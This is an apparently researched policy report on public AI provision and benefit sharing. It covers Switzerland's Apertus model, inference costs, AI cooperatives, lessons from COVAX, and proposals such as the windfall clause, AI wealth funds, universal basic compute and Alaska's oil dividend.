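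Independence is the best argument for a country such as Switzerland to have a public AI model. Antoine Bosselut, a co-leader of Apertus, points out that the owners of ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Swiss users overnight. Nobody can withdraw a model that the Swiss have downloaded and can run on Alps. They still depend on Nvidia for new chips, and SATW notes that Switzerland was fortunate to buy the chips in Alps before the United States restricted exports. Schulthess accepts that the country can be sovereign in AI without being self-sufficient.

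The value of this independence depends on what the public model could do if foreign services stopped. Apertus could keep Ticino's translations going, but it could not replace a leading model for difficult programming. Governments also buy other software from abroad, such as email and spreadsheets, that a language model cannot replace. theCUBE Research reports that the Swiss federal government renewed its Microsoft licences for 140 million francs in the same period.

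Critics also fear that a government could use an official assistant for propaganda. Publishing the model and its data helps outsiders look for bias, but whoever runs the service can still add hidden instructions before each question, telling the model to praise a minister or avoid a scandal. A public service would therefore need to publish those instructions and let independent testers question it without warning. It would also help if ministers could not dismiss the operator. Private companies can also slant their assistants, and few accept such checks, so the risk alone does not rule out a public service.

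### Hosting a model that somebody else built

A government can offer an AI model without training one, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on domestic chips. Supporters of public AI point this out to critics who say that states cannot keep pace. The government can switch when a better model appears. The company that built the model does not receive users' messages, though its training choices may still affect the answers.

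Tan and colleagues argue that open models will do little for most people without public support. Traditional open-source software costs almost nothing to run on an ordinary computer, but a large AI model needs expensive chips to answer each question, a process called inference. They compare such a model to a library so vast that readers have to hire a guide to find a book, so only people who can pay the guide get to read the free books. They want public money to cover inference and the further training that makes a model useful, as well as the initial training.

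Joshua Tan leads the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that would probably benefit from such funding. It offers Apertus free online and relies on computing power from donors, including Amazon and public centres in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia. For September 2025 it set aside 115,000 chip-hours, or about 160 chips running all month. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) compares this to a month of consumer AI use in a city the size of Geneva.

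Running a model to answer simple questions is cheap. The estimate for South Korea's chips used an Nvidia speed test of a model the size of the larger Apertus. A million tokens would cost about 63 cents at that speed, with the same allowance for peak demand and the lowest Indian bid for a B200 chip, ₹323 (about $3.80) an hour. Someone who asks four short questions a day uses 730,000 tokens a year, which would cost about 46 cents. A government could serve 10 million of these people for around $5 million a year in chip rental, less than half the estimated cost of training Apertus. Staff, security and long documents would add to the cost, and a person who had AI agents working all day could cost a hundred times as much.

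These low costs make a public service affordable, but they also explain why private companies already host popular open models at low prices, which weakens the case for one. Tan and colleagues reply that those companies can change their terms at any time. That danger is limited for a popular model, because another host can download the same file and offer it instead. Public money for inference makes more sense for people who cannot pay even a low price, and for models such as Apertus that serve small languages and attract few commercial hosts.

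Relying on other people's models is risky because companies may stop releasing them. Meta has reportedly decided that Llama 4 will be its last open model. Relying on outside models also invites political criticism. Sarvam, an Indian company that received government-backed chips to develop Indian models, announced in November 2026 that it would also host open-weight ones, several of them Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider it fair to ask what the public got for its support, but they mainly blame a policy that picks a few companies without building an industry around them. Indian users may still be better off with the stronger models.

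A middle course is to adapt existing models. AI Singapore has adapted Apertus and several others to handle Southeast Asian languages better. The government pays for the language work that companies neglect and avoids most of the cost of training a model from scratch.

### No certified digital public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A published model file fits that description, but the chips that run it do not. The United Nations and its partners use the related term "digital public good" for open software, data and other content that has certain safeguards and serves development goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies products that qualify.

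*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report supported by the Asian Development Bank, states that the Alliance had not certified any AI system as of July 2026. This is partly because its standard was originally designed for ordinary software, where publishing the code reveals how a program works. An AI system also depends on training data and weights. Publishing all of these could expose private information or make misuse easier, which would conflict with the standard's safeguards. The Alliance is working on rules that fit AI better.

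Open models may therefore benefit the public even though no system has been certified. Apertus has no certificate, although its developers publish more than those of almost any other large model. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend public help with computing power after certification, including for inference. They also want funders to base renewals on regular reports of results rather than on the original certificate. Under that rule, India's programme, which reports chips and approvals in detail, would have to start counting users.

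### Could customers own their AI?

Members of an electric cooperative own the poles but usually buy their power from someone else. An AI cooperative could likewise rent chips, run an open-weight model and give each member a vote on privacy and prices. The Public AI Inference Utility already pools donated computing power from several countries, but its users are not members.

A new cooperative's first obstacle would be its small size. At the Indian price, one B200 chip costs about $33,000 a year, or $41 per person for a cooperative of 800, the number of customers a typical rural power project had in the 1930s. But if each person asked four short questions a day, the chip could serve 72,000 people at 46 cents each per year. A small cooperative would leave nearly all of its capacity unused, so it should buy answers from a larger host instead. If members used agents heavily, at 200,000 tokens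 each per day, one chip could serve only about 720 people, and a cooperative of 800 would need slightly more than one.

The reason for forming one would also be different. Farmers organised because no company would build a line to them, whereas an AI company can serve any village with an internet connection. Members would save little money by owning the service, since private hosts already charge low prices, but they would control who sees their messages and which model they use. That control matters most to organisations with confidential records, such as clinics, law centres and local newspapers, which could share an engineer as well as the chips.

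An AI cooperative would also need different financing. The Rural Electrification Administration allowed 25 years to repay a loan, but chips lose their value within a few years, so the cooperative would have to repay its loan before then, or rent chips by the month and borrow almost nothing. It would still need the legal and technical help that the agency gave farmers. Existing electric and telephone cooperatives would be natural places to start, because they already have members, billing systems and elected boards.

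## Sharing vaccines and AI between countries

Malta's subscriptions, South Korea's free assistants and India's subsidised chips each serve the people of one country. Most countries cannot build a leading AI model, and many cannot afford to subsidise one, so their people's access depends partly on what foreign governments and companies share. COVAX, the largest recent attempt to share a scarce new technology, bought Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It delivered less than half the doses it had planned for 2021, largely because governments that could get vaccines served their own people first.

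### One pool for rich and poor

Gavi, WHO and CEPI, a fund that develops vaccines against epidemics, set up COVAX in the first half of 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had passed its trials. Governments would pay into a pool, COVAX would use the money to sign contracts for about ten candidate vaccines, and every member would get doses of whichever ones worked.

Pooling contracts insured governments against the failure of any one vaccine candidate. Suppose each candidate had a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A government with one contract would have a 20 percent chance of getting a vaccine, while a pool with ten contracts would have an 89 percent chance. But a rich government that could sign six contracts on its own would already have a 74 percent chance, and it would not have to share the doses.

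Richer members paid for their own vaccines, with a down payment of $1.60 a dose if they committed to buy or $3.10 if they wanted the right to turn down a particular vaccine. Donors paid for vaccines for 92 poorer countries. Both groups were supposed to receive doses at the same pace relative to population until each country had enough for 20 percent of its people. For example, if a first shipment of 6.6 million doses went to two countries of 10 million and 100 million people, the smaller would get 600,000 and the larger 6 million, enough to give two doses to 3 percent of each population. The rule was easy to check, but it gave a country with almost no infections as many doses per person as one in the middle of an outbreak.

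### Late doses

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipment of free vaccine reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. By the end of the year it had delivered a little over 900 million doses. WHO had also aimed to vaccinate 40 percent of people by then. The world missed both targets because of vaccine shortfalls, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). COVAX had shipped almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but by then many people no longer wanted them. COVAX was still the main source of vaccine for the poorest countries.

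Rich countries had ordered vaccines directly from the manufacturers. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over, and also took doses from COVAX. In January 2021, COVAX signed its first contract with Pfizer, for up to 40 million doses. That same month, the European Union doubled its own Pfizer order to 600 million.

COVAX could not order as early because it did not have the money. Donors had pledged about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020 and nearly $10 billion by the middle of 2021. The United States, which had refused to take part under President Trump, promised $4 billion of the later total in February 2021, after manufacturers had sold much of that year's output.

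Export bans then stopped some of the doses that COVAX had ordered. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021, as infections surged, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports. This delayed about 90 million doses that COVAX expected in March and April, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Rich countries later donated spare doses, but many were close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned away more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

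### The deaths that earlier vaccination would have prevented

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* used an epidemic model that divides people by age to study 20 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The researchers simulated the early months of vaccination as if these countries had vaccinated at the same daily rate per person as selected rich ones. They estimated that this would have prevented 54 to 94 percent of deaths, depending on the country. In another scenario, the countries received only the doses they actually got, but as early as rich countries did, which would have prevented an estimated 6 to 50 percent of deaths.

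The second scenario is the better guide to what sharing could have achieved, because the first needs far more doses and enough clinics to give them quickly. Neither scenario counts extra deaths in the countries that would have waited longer. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* includes those deaths in a model of 152 countries with five levels of sharing. It finds that more sharing could have cut deaths substantially in poorer countries while raising them only slightly in some donor countries. This holds only if donors still vaccinated their most vulnerable people promptly. Donors left with fewer doses might also have needed to keep restrictions for longer.

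Governments find it hard to defend even a small increase in deaths at home. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* simulates a vaccine producer and a neighbour of similar size. The producer minimises its own deaths by reducing travel and keeping every dose until it has vaccinated everyone. Sharing doses reduces the infections that travellers bring in, but under the study's main assumptions this effect is small. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is more hopeful, using a model of travel across many countries to argue that sharing benefits all of them. Even if that is right, few governments in early 2021 acted as though sharing would benefit them.

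### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's member states have tried to settle the rules before the next pandemic. They adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but it cannot take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Negotiators agreed on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). After a ninth meeting in November, they were aiming to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

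Wealthy countries have already accepted that 20 percent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO, according to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026). Countries disagree about how to hold companies to it. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the start of September's talks wanted binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Under an African proposal, countries or regions would keep their own pathogen data, and a company that wanted it would have to sign one agreement with whoever held it and another with WHO on sharing the benefits. Indonesia, speaking for countries from several regions, said that no country wants its pandemic response "to depend on charity" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

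Richer countries object that contracts would slow research. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the Covid-19 virus's genome in a public database, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly. James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell the finished product in a country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another non-profit, replies that by then the company can refuse the contract. Love's plan would work best for countries with markets that companies want to enter, so the poorest would have little leverage unless larger countries insisted on terms on their behalf. The United States has left WHO and is making its own deals, which NPR reports include health aid in exchange for pathogen data.

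### Access, resources or proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that countries and companies could share.

| What they would share | Examples | Motives | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Subsidised accounts, lower prices in poor countries, open-weight models | Growth and better public services; customers and influence for the supplier's country | Misuse; dependence on a supplier that can withdraw; little benefit without power and internet |
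| Resources for building models | Chips, cloud credits, training, data, technical methods | Self-determination; models that fit local languages and needs | Misuse; more pressure to skimp on safety tests; slower progress at leading companies; chips without engineers to use them |
| Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, larger aid budgets, dividends from AI companies | Growth; help for workers whom AI displaces | Donors and shareholders may refuse to pay; money may not reach the people who need it |

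The motives for sharing AI can conflict. From 2020 to 2023 the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology. Such loans can bring useful products to poor countries, but a government that wants customers for its own companies has little reason to help those customers build competing companies. Training engineers would do more for a country's self-determination, provided they stay. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly remained there in 2022.

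Sharing could also make AI development safer or more dangerous. A country that expects a share of the benefits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to race. Rich countries could offer access in return for safety commitments, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted civilian nuclear power while trying to limit the spread of weapons. But sharing the technology itself might help a country that is far behind catch up enough to join the race. Cash is less likely to have this effect, though a government could spend it on chips.

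Dennis and colleagues also consider the objection that sharing is unnecessary because markets will spread AI anyway. They calculated that moderate monthly use of a leading model through a direct software connection cost $18 in early 2025, about 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. If the price of that level of ability has since fallen 13-fold a year, the same use would cost about 13 cents in December 2026. That would make the objection much stronger for ordinary questions, but no stronger for people without electricity or an internet connection.

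### Does everyone have a claim?

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. It offers five arguments, each with a different weakness.

The argument from human rights is that people have a claim to a technology when they need it for food, health or education. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most of these purposes, and that this claim ends once basic needs are met. The argument from beneficence, which has no such limit, is that people who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it. AI costs a great deal to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gain. Some philosophers reject that comparison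 and think that a large enough sacrifice is never a duty, however much others would gain.

Another argument is that children's prospects depend on the luck of where they are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country, and technology could narrow such gaps. A critic can agree that this is unfair and still deny that it obliges anyone to act. The fourth argument is that AI companies do have an obligation, because they owe something in return for the centuries of shared knowledge they draw on. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people owe nothing for benefits that simply come their way, but AI companies collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. The final argument is that the rules of the world economy hold poor countries back, so those who profit from these rules should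 help put this right.

Together these arguments make a good case against any company's exclusive claim to the benefits of AI. They do not establish how much a company owes, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others. The arguments also don't require a particular method of sharing, so cheap products sold in an ordinary market could meet the obligation. Part of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case for sharing technology instead of money is that governments are not sending enough money. That gives little reason to expect governments to send chips, and more reason to look to companies, which can often serve another country without building anything there.

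### What governments agreed in New Delhi

Governments have committed to much less. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of spreading the benefits of AI. An accompanying charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI sets out a voluntary framework for widening access to the basic resources that AI needs. It does not oblige any country to supply chips, models or money. COVAX had a target, so its shortfall could be measured.

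### Scarce doses and cheap answers

A vaccine dose given in one country can't be given in another, and a chip that is busy with one country's requests can't process another's at the same time. The United States also limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped sales to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. By contrast, anyone who holds a trained model can copy it almost for free and use it to serve people thousands of miles away.

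Whether rich countries could hoard AI as they hoarded vaccines therefore depends on how much computing each person needs. Low-income countries have roughly 700 million people, and about 32 percent of them, or 224 million, use the internet. The table applies the earlier estimates for Nvidia's B200 chip, which rents for about $33,000 a year in India.

| Tokens per person per day | Chips for 224 million people | Yearly chip rental |
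|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (four short answers) | 3,100 | $100 million |
| 20,000 | 31,000 | $1 billion |
| 200,000 (heavy use of agents) | 311,000 | $10 billion |

Giving up 3,100 chips would make little difference to rich countries. But heavy use of agents would cost about as much each year as donors had pledged to COVAX by mid-2021, and would need about eight times as many chips as India's subsidised pool had in March 2026. If agents become the main way people benefit from AI, poor countries could have to wait behind rich ones for access, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines.

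### Suppliers that can switch off

American technology companies have already cut off some foreign customers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Companies in countries on good terms with the United States can also lose service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

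Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could exploit such dependence. It might let another country build its public services around a model, then threaten to withdraw the model. It could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, and offer to lift the restriction in return for political concessions.

Downloading a model removes this danger but makes misuse harder to stop. A company that serves a model remotely can block someone who uses it to plan a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. Once people have their own copies, the company can't block them or recall the model. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest that developers at first offer their most capable systems only through connections they control. A country could use these systems for difficult work and keep an open-weight model on its own or a neighbour's chips as a backup. Hosting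 a backup that anyone can already download adds little to the risk of misuse.

### What to keep from COVAX

An AI scheme should keep pooled buying. Small countries would bargain better together, and they could compare prices, which they cannot do while Malta's contract with OpenAI stays secret. Dennis and colleagues cite Gavi as a precedent for this kind of international subsidy. The contracts should be short-term, because the price of a given ability falls quickly.

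The scheme should also raise money before a shortage begins, since COVAX's late funding left it behind richer buyers in the queue for vaccines. It should hold most of this money as cash, because chips bought years ahead of need would lose much of their value before they were used.

Promises to share should be binding, as poorer countries are demanding in the pandemic talks. Dennis and colleagues likewise say that sharing schemes will probably need ways to hold suppliers to their commitments. A contract might require a company to give a year's notice before withdrawing a model, with a penalty for doing so sooner. But COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute, and India's government stopped the exports anyway. An AI scheme would therefore need suppliers in more than one country as well as the downloaded backup.

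Dividing resources equally by population suits access to AI models but not chips. A remote service can give everyone the same monthly allowance, and an unused allowance costs almost nothing. Chips sent to a country without reliable power or engineers would sit idle, which is why Dennis and colleagues stress that each resource depends on the others. Putting the chips in a regional data centre open to several countries would waste less.

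The AI scheme can do without rich countries as customers. COVAX wanted them partly to spread the risk that a vaccine would fail, but buyers can test an AI model before they pay for it. COVAX's rich members also competed with its poor ones for the same doses. Rich countries might care less about a scheme that did not serve their own people, but belonging to COVAX did not stop them from buying vaccines elsewhere in 2021.

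Dennis and colleagues would begin with internet connections and with narrow tools for health care, farming and public services. These tools carry less risk of misuse than general models, and the connections would still be useful if an AI supplier withdrew.

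## Sharing the income from AI

A government could give everyone good AI and some people could still end up poorer, because AI can do work that people are now paid to do. This is the strongest objection to all access programmes, from free subscriptions to public models. In response, AI companies, politicians and researchers have proposed sharing the income from AI as well as access to it.

### The argument from lost wages

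The objection has five steps:

1. Most adults live mainly on what they earn from work.
2. Electricity helped farmers produce more but could not run a farm without them. Advanced AI may be able to do some whole jobs, at a lower cost than a person's wage.
3. Where it can, employers will hire fewer people for those jobs or pay them less.
4. A free AI account does not restore the lost wage, because employers can get the same work directly from the same AI.
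5. An access programme therefore can't make up for the loss, however good the AI is.

Ownership explains part of the contrast with electricity. A farmer who owned the herd kept the extra income from a milking machine, but an employee usually owns no part of the business that replaces them with AI. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, and the middle fifth about $1,300, according to federal survey figures cited in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (Keithley, 2026). If AI moves income from wages to profits, most households will get little of it back.

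One reply is that free AI lowers the cost of advice, care and schooling. If a household earns $50,000 and spends $5,000 on services that AI could provide for free, free access would make up for a pay cut of up to 10 percent. It would do little for a household that loses the whole $50,000, since rent and food would cost as much as before. Klinova, an adviser to the Windfall Trust, which is concerned with spreading the wealth that AI creates, makes a similar point about poor countries. Smartphones are now common in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation, and cheaper goods would offer limited relief if AI undermined job growth there.

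One can also dispute the second step, because AI may replace only part of most jobs. If AI does 60 percent of the work in a job, each worker can handle 2.5 times as much. Employers then need fewer workers unless customers buy at least 2.5 times as much, which they might do if the price falls far enough.

Recent evidence supports both sides. Technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people in 2026 by early June, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), and Meta, Atlassian and Cloudflare gave investment in AI as a reason. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 20 percent from its 2024 peak. But by Microsoft's count, the total number of American developers was still growing in 2025. The number of young developers could fall while the total grows if employers now give AI the work they used to give beginners and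 hire experienced people to direct it.

Layoffs made to pay for data centres don't show that AI can do the jobs that were cut. Layoff counts also leave out hiring and don't show what happened to the pay of people who kept their jobs. The objection is sound for anyone who loses most of their wages to AI, but the evidence does not yet show that this will happen to most workers.

### Five proposals

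Proposals for sharing the income differ in how much they settle in advance.

| Proposal | What people would share | Who would decide | What would trigger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Part of a company's very large profits | Distributors, still to be chosen | Yearly profit above 0.1 percent of world output |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Returns on shares in AI companies and in firms that use AI | No answer yet | No answer yet |
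| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | Seven commissioners, chosen by the president and Senate | More than $200 million in receipts from AI |
| 5 percent stakes | 5 percent of the stock of each leading AI company | A government fund, on terms still to be agreed | Each company's consent |
| Universal basic compute | An equal share of some of the world's AI computing power | No answer yet | No answer yet |

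### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. As with an income tax, the rates would rise with profits, measured as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

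In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

The clause would yield much less at lower profits. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a company with a profit of $220 billion would owe $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each person on Earth. Ten companies that each earned $119 billion would owe nothing, even if together they had replaced millions of workers. The clause therefore insures people against one company capturing a large part of the world economy, but not against ordinary job losses.

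A company might sign while such profits are unlikely, because the promise then has a low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 percent chance that a company would reach the $5 trillion by 2060, and discounted future payments by 10 percent a year. These assumptions gave the promise an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. The low expected cost also helps legally, because American courts judge directors by what they could reasonably expect when they decided. But a 20 percent chance would raise the expected cost to $13 billion. A company that now expects huge profits has less reason to sign than it had in 2019, and its directors would find the promise harder to justify to shareholders.

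Critics would rather have governments tax the profits and let elected politicians spend the revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but reply that a clause needs agreement from a few companies rather than a political majority, and that it could send money abroad. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way because of concern that taxes may not be enough if a few AI companies earn monopoly profits.

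Companies might also avoid paying, through creative accounting or outright refusal, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that careful drafting can't fully solve this. Klinova raises a deeper worry that all such plans rely on powerful people continuing to share. Workers can strike, but people whose labour nobody needs would have less power to insist on payment.

### Shares in AI companies

OpenAI proposed its fund in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper suggests that the fund hold "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and that citizens could receive the returns directly (quoted in Futurism). It leaves the financing to policymakers and AI companies (The Decoder).

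Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. That risk is real, but shares in AI companies can also insure people against lost wages. If AI replaces many workers, the shares should do well when people need the money, and if AI disappoints, the shares will fall but more people will still have their jobs. The insurance would fail if AI shares crashed in a recession that also cost people their jobs, or if AI replaced workers while competition kept the companies' profits low.

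Sanders introduced a more detailed plan on 18 June. Under the bill, companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5 percent a year could give every American more than $1,000. The bill covers data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

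The threshold gives companies a strong incentive to stay small. A company with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its stock. The windfall clause avoids this problem because its higher rates apply only to additional profits. The payments might also be hard to sustain. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their earnings, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, it would have about half its original shares and votes left after 14 years.

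Sanders wants those votes as much as the money. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises the aims of democratic control and sharing the wealth but prefers a different remedy. These aims can conflict. If the commissioners blocked a profitable product because it harmed people, they would reduce the dividend, and voters who relied on $1,000 a year might object.

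Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't be neutral if it owns part of the AI companies it buys from, taxes and investigates. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, not from private companies' shares. Sanders answers, much as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do, that AI companies built their products on knowledge that other people created. This does not explain why the public's share should be 50 percent rather than 5 or 20.

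The Trump administration has also considered public ownership. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump planned to meet AI companies in June about giving Americans a stake, though no legal mechanism existed for it. By Cato's count, the government already held stakes in 20 companies, including Intel. *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Vice President JD Vance preferred "pre-distribution" (roughly, ownership from the start) to giving away cash.

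By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its stock to a US government fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion and reports no sign that the other companies had agreed. If the fund paid out 4 percent of that value each year, each American would get about $5 a year.

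A tax could raise similar sums without giving the government shares. The federal government already takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits. Raising the rate by about 4 percentage points would bring in the same amount as a 5 percent claim on after-tax profits. One advantage of shares over a tax is that the public also gains when investors expect future profits.

### A share of the computing power

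Altman has also suggested giving people computing power instead of money, an idea often called universal basic compute. In 2024 he imagined everyone getting a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research, as TechSpot reported. A year later he proposed dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. He did not explain who would collect the capacity or make companies hand it over.

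The amount each person receives matters. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes Altman as suggesting "one trillion tokens" each. At the speed and Indian rental price used earlier for Nvidia's B200 chip, a trillion tokens from a medium-sized model would take one chip more than three years to generate and cost about $105,000. Supplying that many tokens to each of eight billion people within a year would take about 25 billion chips, while India's subsidised pool has about 38,000.

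Falling prices would make the gift affordable but also less valuable as income. If the price fell 13-fold a year, a person could sell the trillion tokens for only about $48 after three years. A fixed percentage of the world's computing capacity would hold its value better than a fixed number of tokens, because companies keep adding chips.

Under universal basic compute, someone who has lost a job and owes rent would have to sell their share, whatever form it took, so they would in effect receive a cash payment that varied with the price of computing. The policy would be more useful to people who had a project in mind or who pooled their shares to use for research that no company would fund.

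### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from public wealth every year since 1982. When oil production grew rapidly in the 1970s, legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million, and voters wanted to save some of the later revenue. In 1976 they approved a constitutional amendment that put at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund, according to the ballot summary reproduced by Commonwealth North (2026). The state may invest the principal but not spend it.

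The fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). It received $535 million in royalties that financial year and earned $10.1 billion in net income, so it now grows mainly through its investments. Every adult and child who has lived in the state for a year can get the same dividend, with a few exceptions, such as some people who have been in prison. An electric cooperative, by contrast, returns more to members who spend more on power.

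Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was $1,200 in 2026, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Sabbatini reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that more than 600,000 people were due to receive it. The basic $1,000 was the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

The dividend is small mainly because the state spends most of what it withdraws from the fund on other things. By law, it can withdraw up to 5 percent of the fund's average recent value each year. These withdrawals provide more than 66 percent of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The next withdrawal is $4 billion, or more than $6,000 for each dividend recipient if the state paid it all out. The constitution protects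 the fund's principal but lets legislators decide how to use its income, and they have set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Alaskans also benefit from the services that this money buys, but cutting each person's dividend by $1,000 takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's.

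Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that Alaska's dividend had no detectable effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, despite the common fear that free money will make people stop working. Almost everyone in the state gets the dividend, so they compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. Research on lottery winners implied that the share of Alaskans with jobs would fall by about 1.7 percentage points. The share of Alaskans in part-time work, however, rose by 1.8 points, or 17 percent.

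They suggest that people spent the dividend locally, and that the jobs this created offset the tendency to work less. Their results for different industries fit this explanation only loosely. They can't tell whether the extra part-time workers had cut their hours or had not worked before. The average family received about $3,900 a year, too little to live on, so the study is good evidence that a modest dividend does not cause many people to stop working. It can't show what would happen if the payment were large enough to replace a wage, or how people would live on such a payment if there were no jobs to return to.

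### A dividend of $29

Suppose an American fund owns 5 percent of AI companies worth $5 trillion in total and pays out 4 percent of its value each year to 340 million people. The payment is:

stake × value of the companies × payout rate ÷ population

The fund would be worth $250 billion and pay out $10 billion a year, or about $29 per person. It would hold $735 for each person, compared with about $150,000 for each recipient in Alaska's fund.

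| Stake | Value of the companies | Payout rate | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 trillion | 4% | $29 |
| 5% | $50 trillion | 4% | $294 |
| 50% | $5 trillion | 4% | $294 |
| 5% | $170 trillion | 4% | $1,000 |
| 50% | $14 trillion (Sanders's estimate) | 5% | $1,029 |
| 50% | $50 trillion | 4% | $2,941 |

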